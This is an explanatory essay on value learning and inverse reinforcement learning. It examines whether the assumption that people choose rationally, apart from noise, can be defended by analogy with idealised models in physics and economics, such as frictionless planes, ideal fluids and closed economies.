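# Idealised Models in Science and the Assumption of Human Rationality in Value Learning

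## The rationality assumption and the argument from physics

Value learning is the attempt to have an artificial intelligence (AI) system learn what people want, instead of having programmers write it down in code. According to the reference entry *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed it in the 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". The system considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood, which it estimates from what people do and say, such as the routes they drive, the demonstrations they give a robot, and the chatbot answers they prefer.

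Inferring what someone wants from such evidence requires an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. Most researchers in the field assume that people choose rationally, or rationally apart from random noise, though they know this is false. A defender can reply that physicists learned a great deal from frictionless planes, and economists from perfectly rational traders, and that nobody thinks less of those fields for it. Whether this defence works depends on whether the rationality assumption plays the same role in value learning as the false models did in physics and economics.

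### What the algorithms need

A reward function represents what an agent wants by giving each outcome or step a number. A reward function for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A program can then learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, a method called reinforcement learning. For most tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, gives the examples of a robot arm that should grasp an object safely and a language model that should always be polite. For either task, it is extremely hard to write a reward function that a program could never maximise in some unintended way.

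In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the researcher observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Economists had long done something similar under the name of revealed preference, inferring what people prefer from what they choose.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a demonstrator doesn't need the inferred reward function to match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as the robot copies well. The match is essential when the aim is to find out what the demonstrator prefers. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the most demanding version of this second use, which is to learn a utility function (for present purposes, the same thing as a reward function) that captures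 what humans care about, so that an AI system can pursue it more capably than humans could.

"What humans care about" has no formal definition, though, so the algorithms use a stand-in for it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely on "preferences" instead. They began checking whether papers defined human values only after noticing how few did. Their sample came from papers citing four influential works on language assistants and learning from human feedback, so the count is more informative about that branch of the field than about IRL, but both use preferences as a stand-in for values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, dispute three assumptions that build on one another in work that learns preferences from behaviour: that people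 approximately maximise expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values.

People may not have one fixed set of values to define. Saarinen (2024), in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, points out how much the values people act on shift with small changes in context. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but probably not if it's your sister's bachelorette party.

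An IRL algorithm needs a human model, which is an assumed rule linking a person's reward function to their behaviour. More data cannot remove this need. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Stuart Armstrong notes that the simplest explanations of human behaviour include that we are always fully rational, that we are always fully anti-rational, and that we have no preferences. All of these fit the same actions. Better prediction, the usual standard of success in machine learning, doesn't solve the problem either. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano observes that a perfectly accurate model of a person lets you imitate that person perfectly, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine must rely on the human model to identify which actions were mistakes.

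### Three standard human models

Skalse and Abate identify three human models that dominate the IRL literature. In all three, a person in some state s chooses an action a and collects reward over time, with later rewards counting for less by a constant factor per step. Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

Under *optimality*, the person always takes an action with the highest Q. This is so strict that if someone in the same situation takes the bus nine times and the train once, an observer who assumes optimality has to conclude that bus and train are exactly equally good.

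*Boltzmann rationality* allows for slips. Better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose two options are worth 2 and 1, and β = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the person takes the better option with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. That probability is 50% at β = 0 and 95% at β = 3. For a given β, only the difference in worth matters, so options worth 102 and 101 also give 73% at β = 1.

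Value learning uses the formula in reverse. An observer sees someone choose the first option 73% of the time, assumes β = 1, and infers that the first option is worth 1 more than the second. If the observer had assumed β = 0.5, the same choices would have implied a gap of 2. The choices determine only the product of β and the gap, so the inferred strength of the person's preference depends on how reliable the observer assumes the person to be.

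The third model, *maximum causal entropy*, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the person's choices (a measure of how unpredictable they are) multiplied by a weight α. For a single choice with α = 1, the result is again 73%. The model differs from Boltzmann rationality over sequences of choices. A Boltzmann-rational person rates each action as if every later step will be perfect, while an entropy-maximising person allows for the randomness of their later choices.

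Economists derived almost the same mathematics from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. That branch assumes that the person makes no mistakes, and that the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the person sees. If the unseen part follows a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities take the same exponential form. The two explanations give the same predictions, but the difference between them matters a good deal for a machine that is supposed to help. If the person makes mistakes, the other 27% of choices are errors to correct, but if the observer is missing information, the person had a reason for those choices.

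These models are still in everyday use. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe IRL as assuming an approximately optimal human, and call this a big limitation. The robotics paper *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from Boltzmann rationality but gives each feature of the task its own β, since a demonstrator may attend closely to one feature and hardly at all to another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward function fitted to people's comparisons of its outputs, commonly applies the same formula to pairs, so a rater comparing answers worth 2 and 1 is assumed to prefer the first 73% of the time. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though, practitioners judge the method mostly by how well the trained model performs, and much less by whether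 it has measured anyone's values. A false human model therefore matters less to them.

The approach can work. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Christiano had already granted in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a simple model of error can be good enough for driving from point A to point B, though he doubted that it would do for designing a city or running a company.

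### How people depart from the models

Shah, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2020), gave hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue the near term, as a canonical example of a bias. For example, someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The standard models cannot produce this pair of preferences. They discount future rewards by a constant factor per day, so a one-day wait reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whenever it occurs, and the preference should not flip.

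People also hold false beliefs about the world. If a driver takes the coast road because she wrongly believes it is faster, an observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate would think she enjoys the coast.

Some people don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a user of a film service who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. The early choices are exploration, so an algorithm that assumes the user is already choosing near-optimally will misinterpret them.

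These errors do not behave like noise. Under Boltzmann rationality with any β above zero, the best option is the most likely choice, so an observer with enough data will identify it. But the driver with the false belief takes the coast road every day, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

An assumed human model is misspecified when it doesn't match how people really behave. Skalse and Abate accept that all three standard models are misspecified in most applications. They also think nobody will ever build a human model that avoids misspecification outside very narrow domains, so they prove how much error of various kinds each model can tolerate.

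### Idealisation, approximation and omission

An idealisation is a false simplification made deliberately so that people can work with a model or understand it. Philosophers already teach the term with examples from both physics and human choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists frictionless planes and "omniscient and fully rational agents" together as well-known examples. The philosopher Angela Potochnik also pairs the two. Ravichandran (2026) quotes the passage in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* and admits to having made the rationality assumption too.

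Leaving something out of a model, which many philosophers call abstraction, differs from idealising. A model of the planets that gives their positions over time and ignores their colour is incomplete, but everything in it may be true. Likewise, leaving the driver's age out of a model of route choice introduces no falsehood, but treating the driver's errors as random does.

The distinction between idealisation and approximation is subtler and matters more here. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) bases it on what a statement refers to. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first.

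Norton's example is a body of unit mass falling through a thin medium with friction coefficient k. Its exact speed after time t is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Early in the fall v = gt is nearly right. With k = 0.1 per second it is about 5% too high after one second and nearly 60% too high after ten. Used as an inexact statement about the real body, v = gt is an approximation. Someone who instead imagines a different body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt holds exactly, and lets that body stand in for the real one, has made an idealisation. One can always step back down, by throwing away the imaginary body and keeping the formula.

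For the rational chooser, "This person takes the better-paid job about 73% of the time" is an approximation, a rough statement about a real person. Value learning also needs an imaginary agent who has a reward function and chooses by Boltzmann's rule, because the researcher is looking for the reward function, and it belongs to that agent. If the researcher falls back on the approximation, as Norton allows, they are left with a table of how often the person makes each choice. The table may be an excellent basis for prediction, but it contains nothing about what the person wants.

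Norton adds that a stand-in may work for one property and fail for another. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in a study of how blocks stack, but not in a study of how they float. Similarly, a Boltzmann-rational agent might closely match a person's choices and still have the wrong reward function.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the defence of the rationality assumption runs as follows.

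1. Physics and economics made progress with models that their users knew to be false.
2. The assumption that people choose rationally, apart from noise, is a false model of the same kind.
3. So the assumption is a sound basis for designing AI systems that learn what people want.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Galileo's study of motion without friction is the standard case in physics, and in economics Milton Friedman famously defended unrealistic assumptions on the ground that good predictions justify them. The second premise needs testing. For it to support the conclusion, "of the same kind" has to mean that the rationality assumption is used for a purpose that false models have served well before, and under the conditions that let them succeed. If the phrase means only "false, and adopted on purpose", the premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, since plenty of deliberately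 false models have been useless.

A false model can do at least five such jobs. It can help *explain*. Thomas Schelling's model of housing, which Ravichandran uses as a running example, moves simulated households around a grid by one crude rule. Even when each household is content with 30% of its neighbours being like itself, households end up with almost 70% of their neighbours alike, so mild preferences are enough to produce segregation. A false model can also *predict*, as v = gt does for the first second of a fall. It can *measure* something hidden, as IRL does when it infers a reward function from choices. It can help scientists *explore*, as the early equations for predators and prey did. They fit no actual population well but gave ecologists a starting point for better ones. Finally, it can guide *design*. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners, assumed rational, that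 economists used to simulate the effects of new tax rates before they became law.

An assumption that does one of these jobs well may not do another well. Ravichandran studied communities in which people observe their predecessors and settle for less ambitious goals, and modelled the people as rational. This assumption helped with explanation, because it showed that rationality alone does not protect anyone from a bad outcome. But it also made it harder to judge whether the financial support that worked in the model would matter in the real world, which hindered design. Value learning that aims to find out what people want and then act on it relies on the rationality assumption first for measurement and then for design.

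## Frictionless planes and how a false assumption is checked

Defenders of false assumptions usually start with the frictionless plane. No plane is frictionless, but physicists can find out how much error the assumption introduces and reduce it, as Galileo did.

### Galileo's groove

Galileo wanted to know how falling bodies gain speed. They fall too fast for the clocks he had, so he slowed the motion down by rolling a ball along a gently sloping board. He describes the apparatus in *Two New Sciences*, a dialogue of 1638 that the University of Virginia has made available online. He cut a groove into a board about 12 cubits long (a cubit is roughly half a metre), polished it, lined it with smooth parchment and rolled a hard, round bronze ball down it. He timed each run by letting a thin jet of water flow into a glass and then weighing the water. The ball covered a quarter of the distance in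 half the time, and over a hundred repetitions the distance always grew as the square of the time. The historian Alexandre Koyré doubted that Galileo had done all the experiments he described, but a book from UMA Editorial, the University of Málaga's press, describes how its author later repeated this one.

Galileo's theory left out resistance altogether. One of his speakers accepts its main principle only on condition that the planes are "hard and smooth" and the ball perfectly round, which no real plane or ball is. Physicists now put the friction back with an extra term. For a block sliding down a slope at angle θ, the acceleration is

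a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the friction force to the force pressing the two surfaces together. With μ = 0 this becomes g sin θ, the frictionless formula that students learn from pages such as Eckerd College's *Motion on an Incline*. At 30 degrees the frictionless formula gives 4.9 m/s². The full formula gives the following.

| μ | Acceleration (m/s²) | Frictionless answer too high by |
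|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | about 650% |

Anyone who can measure the coefficient of friction, μ, can therefore work out how wrong the frictionless answer will be before relying on it, and can reduce the error by polishing the surface.

With enough friction, the frictionless model is wrong about whether a block moves at all. A block at rest on a 30-degree slope will not start to slide if the coefficient of static friction, which describes the grip between surfaces not yet in motion, is above tan 30°, or about 0.58. The frictionless model still predicts an acceleration of 4.9 m/s². The corrected formula also fails here, since with μ = 0.6 it gives −0.2 m/s², which would mean the resting block starts moving uphill.

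The effect of friction depends on the slope as well as the surface. Galileo raised one end of his board by one or two cubits, an angle of about 5 to 10 degrees. At the lower angle, a sliding block with μ = 0.05 would lose 60% of its acceleration to friction, compared with 9% at 30 degrees. A rolling ball loses far less, so using a ball brought the experiment much closer to the frictionless case that the theory assumes.

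Rolling introduces its own error, though, because some of the ball's energy goes into spin. On a flat board, a solid ball accelerates at only 5/7 of g sin θ. Galileo's hundred repetitions could not have revealed this, because distance still grows as the square of the time when the acceleration is lower by a constant factor. His law was right and the runs were good evidence for it, but if he had used them to calculate the acceleration of free fall, his answer would have been nearly 30% too low.

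In a later part of the dialogue, which a physics teacher has annotated in the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Projectiles*, Galileo derives the parabolic path of a projectile. Another speaker objects that air slows everything down and that a flat plane is not everywhere equally far from the centre of the Earth. Galileo's spokesman accepts both objections, but argues that the second error is tiny because artillery never carries more than four miles and the centre of the Earth is thousands of miles away. He says air resistance varies too much with shape, weight and speed for an exact law, so he proposes to prove the theorems without it and apply them "with such limitations as experience will teach", choosing dense, round projectiles to keep the resistance low.

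Galileo also had evidence that the error from ignoring air resistance was small. When a lead ball and an oak ball of the same size are dropped from 150 or 200 cubits, the lead ball finishes ahead by less than a hundredth of the height, though it weighs ten times as much. If air slowed light bodies much more than heavy ones, the gap would be far larger. He also knew where the theory would fail. He made an exception for shots from firearms, and he expected any body that falls far enough to stop accelerating.

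### Putting the complications back

The philosopher Ernan McMullin named this practice Galilean idealisation in a 1985 paper, and Michael Weisberg later counted it as one of three kinds of idealisation. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi 2022), a seminar handout on McMullin's paper, explains McMullin's distinction between construct idealisation, which simplifies the model, and causal idealisation, which simplifies the physical situation. Setting μ to zero is a construct idealisation, and lining a groove with parchment is a causal one. Galileo needed both, since the polished groove allowed him to test the simplified theory.

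De-idealisation means replacing a false assumption with a less false one and seeing what changes. McMullin's example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which Luo and Chua (2026) re-examine in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. Bohr modelled hydrogen as an electron orbiting a fixed nucleus, as though the nucleus were infinitely heavy, and he ignored relativity. He also assumed that the orbiting electron gives off no radiation, although the physics of the day implied that it must. From this model he calculated the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and his result matched the measured value to three figures.

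The first two assumptions each have a counterpart of μ. A real hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and putting that figure into the model shifts the energy levels by about 0.05%. For relativity, the counterpart is the electron's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, v/c, which is about 1/137 in the lowest orbit. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model in 1916. His version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, in which lines that look single are several lines close together. It reduces to Bohr's model when v is far below c, so Bohr's main results had not depended on leaving relativity out.

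McMullin drew a larger conclusion, which Saatsi (2015) quotes at length in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*. He argued that if Bohr's model had fitted the data without resembling the atom, nobody would have had reason to expect that correcting one of its simplifications would yield a new and successful prediction. The correction did yield one, so he concluded that the model was probably roughly true. Bakshi calls a similar argument of McMullin's "a cheap way out", and the later history of the atom supports the complaint. Electrons do not travel in orbits of the kind Bohr drew, and physicists gave up the Bohr–Sommerfeld model partly because, as Luo and Chua recount, it kept disagreeing with experiments despite repeated refinements. Yet Paul Dirac's 1928 equation, which has no such orbits, gives the same fine-structure formula as Sommerfeld's.

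So Sommerfeld's correction showed that ignoring relativity had caused little error, but it was poor evidence that the orbit existed. In value learning, the reward function is like the orbit, because it is the hidden thing the researcher hopes to learn from the model. Someone could correct several false assumptions about how people choose, and improve the predictions each time, without showing that people have a reward function.

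Saatsi prefers to ask whether a model still succeeds when its false assumption is varied. The frictionless plane does well on this test because its success doesn't depend on friction being exactly zero. On a 30-degree slope, a model with the friction coefficient μ fixed at 0.01 or 0.02 would predict the slide of a polished block about as well as one with μ at zero.

### When a small factor has a large effect

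The philosopher Ronald Laymon stated the condition for reasoning from an ideal case to a real one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, if one imagines refining the real system step by step towards the ideal, its behaviour must also move closer to the ideal system's behaviour. The sliding block meets this condition, since its acceleration climbs steadily towards 4.9 m/s² as μ falls. However, in *Using Scott Domains to Explicate the Notions of Approximate and Idealized Data* (1987), Laymon shows that a theory may give better and better predictions from more and more realistic inputs and still be false.

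Some systems do not meet the condition. Physicists call a limit singular when a system's behaviour at the limit differs from the behaviour it approaches as it nears the limit. Drag is the classic example. An ideal fluid has no viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey run more slowly than water, and a body moving steadily through such a fluid should meet no resistance. *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) gives a short argument from energy. Pushing a body against drag takes work, which adds energy to the fluid. Without viscosity that energy cannot turn into heat, and in a smooth, steady flow it cannot escape into the distance, so there can be no drag.

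Engineers write the drag on a ball as ½ρU²AC, where ρ is the density of the fluid, U the speed, A the ball's cross-section and C a drag coefficient measured by experiment. For a smooth ball in a fast stream, viscosity can fall a hundredfold while C stays at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, although the theory of smooth flow gives C = 0 at a viscosity of exactly zero.

It took a century to trace the false prediction of zero drag to the assumption of a frictionless fluid. In 1745 Leonhard Euler followed a thin channel of fluid around a body and found that the forces cancel if the fluid regains its original speed and direction behind the body. He was willing to believe this of the ether that supposedly surrounded the planets, but not of air or water, so for those he ended his channel partway round. In 1766 Jean-Charles Borda also derived zero drag, from the conservation of energy, and concluded that the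 principle did not apply to the problem. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, who had earlier refused to accept zero drag, recognised in 1768 that the theory did imply it, at least for bodies with matching front and back halves. This result is now called d'Alembert's paradox. Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant pointed to the missing viscosity only in 1846. Until then, according to Grimberg and colleagues, people had blamed their difficulties with drag on inadequate mathematics rather than on the idealised fluid. They had little to compare that fluid with, since the equations for a viscous fluid date only from the 1820s.

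In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl explained how such slight friction could matter so much. He proposed that friction has a significant effect only very near the body (Anderson, 2005, *Ludwig Prandtl's Boundary Layer*). Fluid touching the surface sticks to it, so the speed has to climb from zero to that of the surrounding stream within a thin boundary layer. If viscosity falls, the layer gets thinner and the change in speed across it steeper, so friction never becomes negligible inside the layer. But while the layer stays thin and close to the body, the predicted drag still vanishes with the viscosity, according to notes on the paradox from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering (2000). Drag remains because the layer breaks away towards the rear and leaves a wake of low-pressure fluid, so the higher pressure in front holds the body back.

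The ideal fluid is still useful. Anderson notes that engineers can ignore friction when calculating the pressure distribution over a body, but not when calculating the drag from fluid rubbing along its surface.

Value learning has a singular limit too. As β rises, the choices of a Boltzmann-rational person approach those of a perfectly rational one, but an observer can learn how strongly the person prefers one option to another only while β is finite. Suppose one option is worth 1 more than another and β is 10. The person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, and an observer who knows β and has enough data can work out from those mistakes that the gap is 1. A perfectly rational person never picks the worse option, and would choose the same way if the gap were 100, so the observer can learn which option is better but not by how much. Assuming perfect rationality therefore works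 well for predicting the choices of a nearly perfectly rational person, but not for measuring the strength of their preferences.

### Whether idealisations need checking at all

Many philosophers think that McMullin's procedure describes only a small part of science. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues against what he calls the standard view, on which idealisations are harmless because they distort only what doesn't matter. One of his examples is the lattice gas, a computer model of fluids. Its particles are points that hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid in one of six directions. When certain groups of particles meet, they turn by 60 degrees and move on. No real fluid is made of particles like these, but with enough of them the model reproduces many of the ways that real fluids flow. The model has no missing friction term that a scientist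 could restore to make it more like water.

Rice's other main example comes from the theory of phase transitions, such as boiling. To get a truly abrupt change out of the equations, physicists have to assume infinitely many particles. This assumption distorts the process they want to explain, and Rice argues that they cannot remove it without losing the explanation. He calls such models holistic distortions. In his view, they are justified by universality, the fact that systems with very different parts can show the same large-scale behaviour.

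In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) question whether scientists can reverse an idealisation. Modellers usually begin with something simple rather than subtracting from a full description of the world. Adding to the model later takes fresh invention, because models are much less flexible than the idea of reversal suggests. Angela Potochnik goes further and calls idealisations rampant and unchecked. She argues that some are permanent because nobody is trying to remove them, and that scientists put little effort even into controlling their influence.

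Luo and Chua reply that these critics set an impossible standard. If justifying a model required returning to a complete description of its target, physicists could not have justified Bohr's model of the atom in the 1920s, because nobody knew what was inside a proton. Scientists instead compare the model with a less idealised one, which may have faults of its own, and find the range over which the two agree.

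The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that ignore one another. Johannes van der Waals added a constant a for the attraction between molecules and a constant b for the room they take up:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

When both constants are zero, van der Waals's equation reduces to the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at room temperature, the ideal law gives a pressure 0.4% higher than van der Waals's equation does in a 25-litre container, and 25% higher in a half-litre one. Van der Waals's equation is also inexact, because it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it is accurate enough to show where the ideal law is safe to use.

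Some assumptions have no constant to adjust, and Luo and Chua describe other ways to check them. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that the singularities inside them were products of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities form under much more general conditions, without symmetry. Assumptions can also be checked against measurements. Newton's theory at first seemed to account for only half of the observed drift in the Moon's orbit, until Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one step further and accounted for the other half.

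Another of their cases, the Ising model, is weaker. Physicists came to accept this model, a grid of up-or-down arrows first devised for magnets, in the 1960s, partly because of its predictions for gases near the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. For one quantity it predicted 5.2, when experiments suggested about 4.2. Older theories predicted 3, so the Ising model was only slightly closer. Its standing owed more to later refinements of both the model and the experiments, which narrowed the gap.

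On measurement and design, Luo and Chua are more convincing. Potochnik argues largely from what scientists do, but an assumption is not safe to rely on just because scientists often leave it unchecked. Rice's argument also relies on checks. Physicists believe in universality because a technique called renormalisation lets them show which details of a system make no difference to its large-scale behaviour. Luo and Chua side with those who say that a large finite number of particles is enough, rather than an infinite number. The water in a kettle has so many molecules that no instrument could distinguish the very steep change as it boils from a perfectly abrupt one.

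Universality would in any case be an odd defence for value learning, because it supports conclusions about what very different systems have in common. A machine meant to help someone needs information about how that person's wants differ from other people's.

### A coefficient of friction for people

Physicists can safely ignore friction because they can measure and reduce its coefficient, μ, and know how each value of μ changes the answer. The rationality assumption would deserve the same trust if human error had a comparable quantity.

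β is the obvious candidate. Its effect on the answer is known, but it is hard to measure, since choices reveal only its product with the gap between options. A researcher could get round this by using choices whose worth is already known, such as offering people $10 or $9 and counting how often they take the $9. But then the researcher has to assume that people are equally reliable when they choose a house or a medical treatment. Laymon (1989), in *Applying idealized scientific theories to Engineering*, identifies this as the engineer's standing problem: an experiment shows how well a theory fits one case, and the engineer needs to know how well it will fit the next.

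A researcher can also try to reduce the errors, much as Galileo polished his groove. People choose better with more time, fewer options and accurate information. If the driver who takes the coast road sees the travel times for both routes and switches to the other one, the observer learns that she never cared about the coast. But while polishing the groove did not alter gravity, a new setting may alter what people want as well as how well they choose, because the values they act on shift with small changes in context.

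Some biases can be expressed as a number. Economists often model present bias by multiplying the value of everything that is not immediate by a factor b, where b = 1 gives the standard model. If we ignore ordinary discounting over a single day, someone with b = 0.95 values tomorrow's $110 at $104.50 today, so they wait for it rather than take $100 now. Someone with b = 0.9 values it at $99 and takes the $100. Both would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. As Sommerfeld did, a researcher can put the missing factor back, estimate its size and see which conclusions change.

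False beliefs have no such number. One could count them, but Laymon's condition requires the inferred reward function to improve as the count falls, and it need not do so. Suppose the driver holds a hundred false beliefs about the roads around her town, and someone corrects all of them except the belief that the coast road is faster. By that count she is 99% of the way to the ideal, but an observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate will still conclude that she takes the coast road because she likes the view.

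## Sorting false assumptions by the job they do

An assumption can be sound even if nobody can quantify its error. Scientists make false assumptions for several reasons, and the evidence needed to justify an assumption depends on the reason for making it. Philosophers sort these reasons in two main ways, either by what the modeller is trying to achieve or by the true claim that the false assumption might stand for.

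### Weisberg's three kinds

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealisations by how scientists justify them. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem to make it solvable, and expect to undo the simplification as computers and mathematics improve. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the core causes of a phenomenon and may never put the rest back. In multiple-models idealisation, they keep several incompatible models of the same thing because no single model serves all their purposes.

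Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of farming shows the appeal of the minimalist kind. *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions* (Mäki, 2020) describes the model as a flat, evenly fertile plain with one town at its centre and farmers who are rational and perfectly informed. Land near the town is expensive, but crops grown there are cheap to deliver. Farmers who balance the two costs end up dividing the plain into rings, each with its own use. Thünen knew that real farmland has rivers, hills and farmers who make bad decisions, but he argued that he had to leave these out to isolate the effect of distance.

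Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave a classic reason for keeping several models. Biologists want models that are general, realistic and precise, but no model can be all three at once. Many fishery biologists give up generality to get accurate short-term predictions about a particular species. Physicists who move into biology usually give up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only which of two groups of species would have more of a given quantity.

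A researcher could defend the rationality assumption in any of these ways. The minimalist defence would be that wants are the core cause of what people do and errors are side influences, like Thünen's rivers. That might be enough to explain traffic across a whole city, but it fails for the driver on the coast road, whose false belief is the whole reason for her route.

The multiple-models defence works for separate products. A team building a navigation app and a team building a chatbot can use incompatible models of people, as long as each product works. But a machine that acts on one person's wants needs a single estimate of those wants. If someone picks the better of two free options 73% of the time, that option is worth $1 more to them than the other at β = 1, but $2 more at β = 0.5. If the better option then costs $1.50 more than the other, the machine should buy it at β = 0.5 but not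 at β = 1.

Weisberg's scheme describes what a modeller hopes to do, so it cannot settle whether the assumption is any good. Judging the assumption requires knowing what the modeller is claiming about the world.

### What a false sentence can stand for

The second scheme began as a reply to Milton Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions in economics. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, objected that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption: that a factor has a negligible effect, that the theory applies only in a certain domain, and that a simplification helps in developing the theory. Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, revised the scheme, and Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, added a category for assumptions that scientists make because they could not otherwise solve the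 problem.

Hindriks also distinguished first-order from second-order assumptions. A first-order assumption states that some factor is absent or has no effect, and it often doesn't matter if this is false. A second-order assumption gives the reason or purpose for making the first-order one, and it needs to be true.

The standard illustration comes from Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*. Many economic models assume a closed economy, with no exports or imports. This is false of nearly every country, but an economist who assumes it may be making any of four other claims.

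| Reading | What "the economy is closed" stands for | What decides whether that is true |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Foreign trade has too small an effect to matter for this purpose | The effect of trade, and the accuracy the user needs |
| Applicability | The model is only for economies with little or no foreign trade | How far the model's results hold in economies that trade |
| Tractability | Assuming a closed economy makes the problem easier to solve | The mathematics |
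| Early-step | A later version of the model will include foreign trade | What the modellers go on to do |

Suppose that ignoring trade shifts a forecast of inflation by 0.2 percentage points. The claim that trade's effect is negligible is then true for a central bank that needs the forecast to be accurate to within half a point, even though the economy is not closed, but false for one that needs it to be accurate to within a tenth of a point. Mäki adds that, at a given level of accuracy, the claim is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, which depends more on trade.

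The tractability claim, by contrast, is equally true of both countries. Leaving out trade would simplify the equations even for a country that imported all its food. Tractability is therefore a reason to make the assumption, but no reason to think the results will hold in the real economy. Mäki groups the tractability claim with others that, even if true, would be facts about economists rather than the economy, such as that closed-economy models are good for teaching, that they are beautiful, or that one journal insists on them while another rejects them.

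Early-step claims have the same weakness, and those about the future have another. A reader can check that a textbook assumes a closed economy in its early chapters and adds trade later. But when a modeller promises to add trade in a future version, nobody can yet check that it will happen, and a promise or a hope is neither true nor false. In his 2000 paper, Mäki accepted Musgrave's reply to Friedman for every kind of assumption except this one.

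Hindriks and Weisberg both closely link assumptions made for tractability to their later correction. In Hindriks's example, Newton had to treat each planet as the only one orbiting the Sun, because the mathematics for including the other planets' pull came only after his death. Hindriks argues that a realist will want to drop such assumptions when possible, since they are not even approximately true. Fuller (2025) takes up the Newton example in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*

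Mäki thinks a scientist who adopts an assumption to make a problem solvable need not always drop it, because the scientist may later discover that the missing factor hardly matters. Newton's case partly supports him. Newton assumed a single planet because the problem was too hard otherwise, but whether the assumption is safe to keep depends on how strongly the other planets pull. Even Jupiter, the heaviest planet, has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the assumption gives nearly the right orbit over a few years, though not over centuries.

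### "People are Boltzmann-rational", read four ways

On the negligibility reading, "people are Boltzmann-rational" means people's departures from Boltzmann's rule barely change the reward function an observer infers. This is much harder to satisfy than the requirement that the departures barely change people's choices.

Suppose a person chooses between two options, of which the worse is the default. One time in ten they take the default without thinking. Otherwise they follow Boltzmann's rule with β = 1. An observer who knows β but not the habit sees them pick the better option with frequency p, and infers the gap in worth from

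gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

| True gap | Boltzmann's rule predicts the better option | The person picks the better option | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 47% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 100% | 90% | 2.2 |

The rule's predictions are never off by more than ten percentage points, which might be accurate enough for a shop forecasting its sales. The inferred gaps are much less accurate, since the observer gets the weakest preference backwards and can hardly tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 50. The habit is still negligible for a machine that only has to choose between options 1 apart, because the better option still comes out ahead. But it matters when a machine has to decide whose strong preference should give way, because that requires comparing large gaps.

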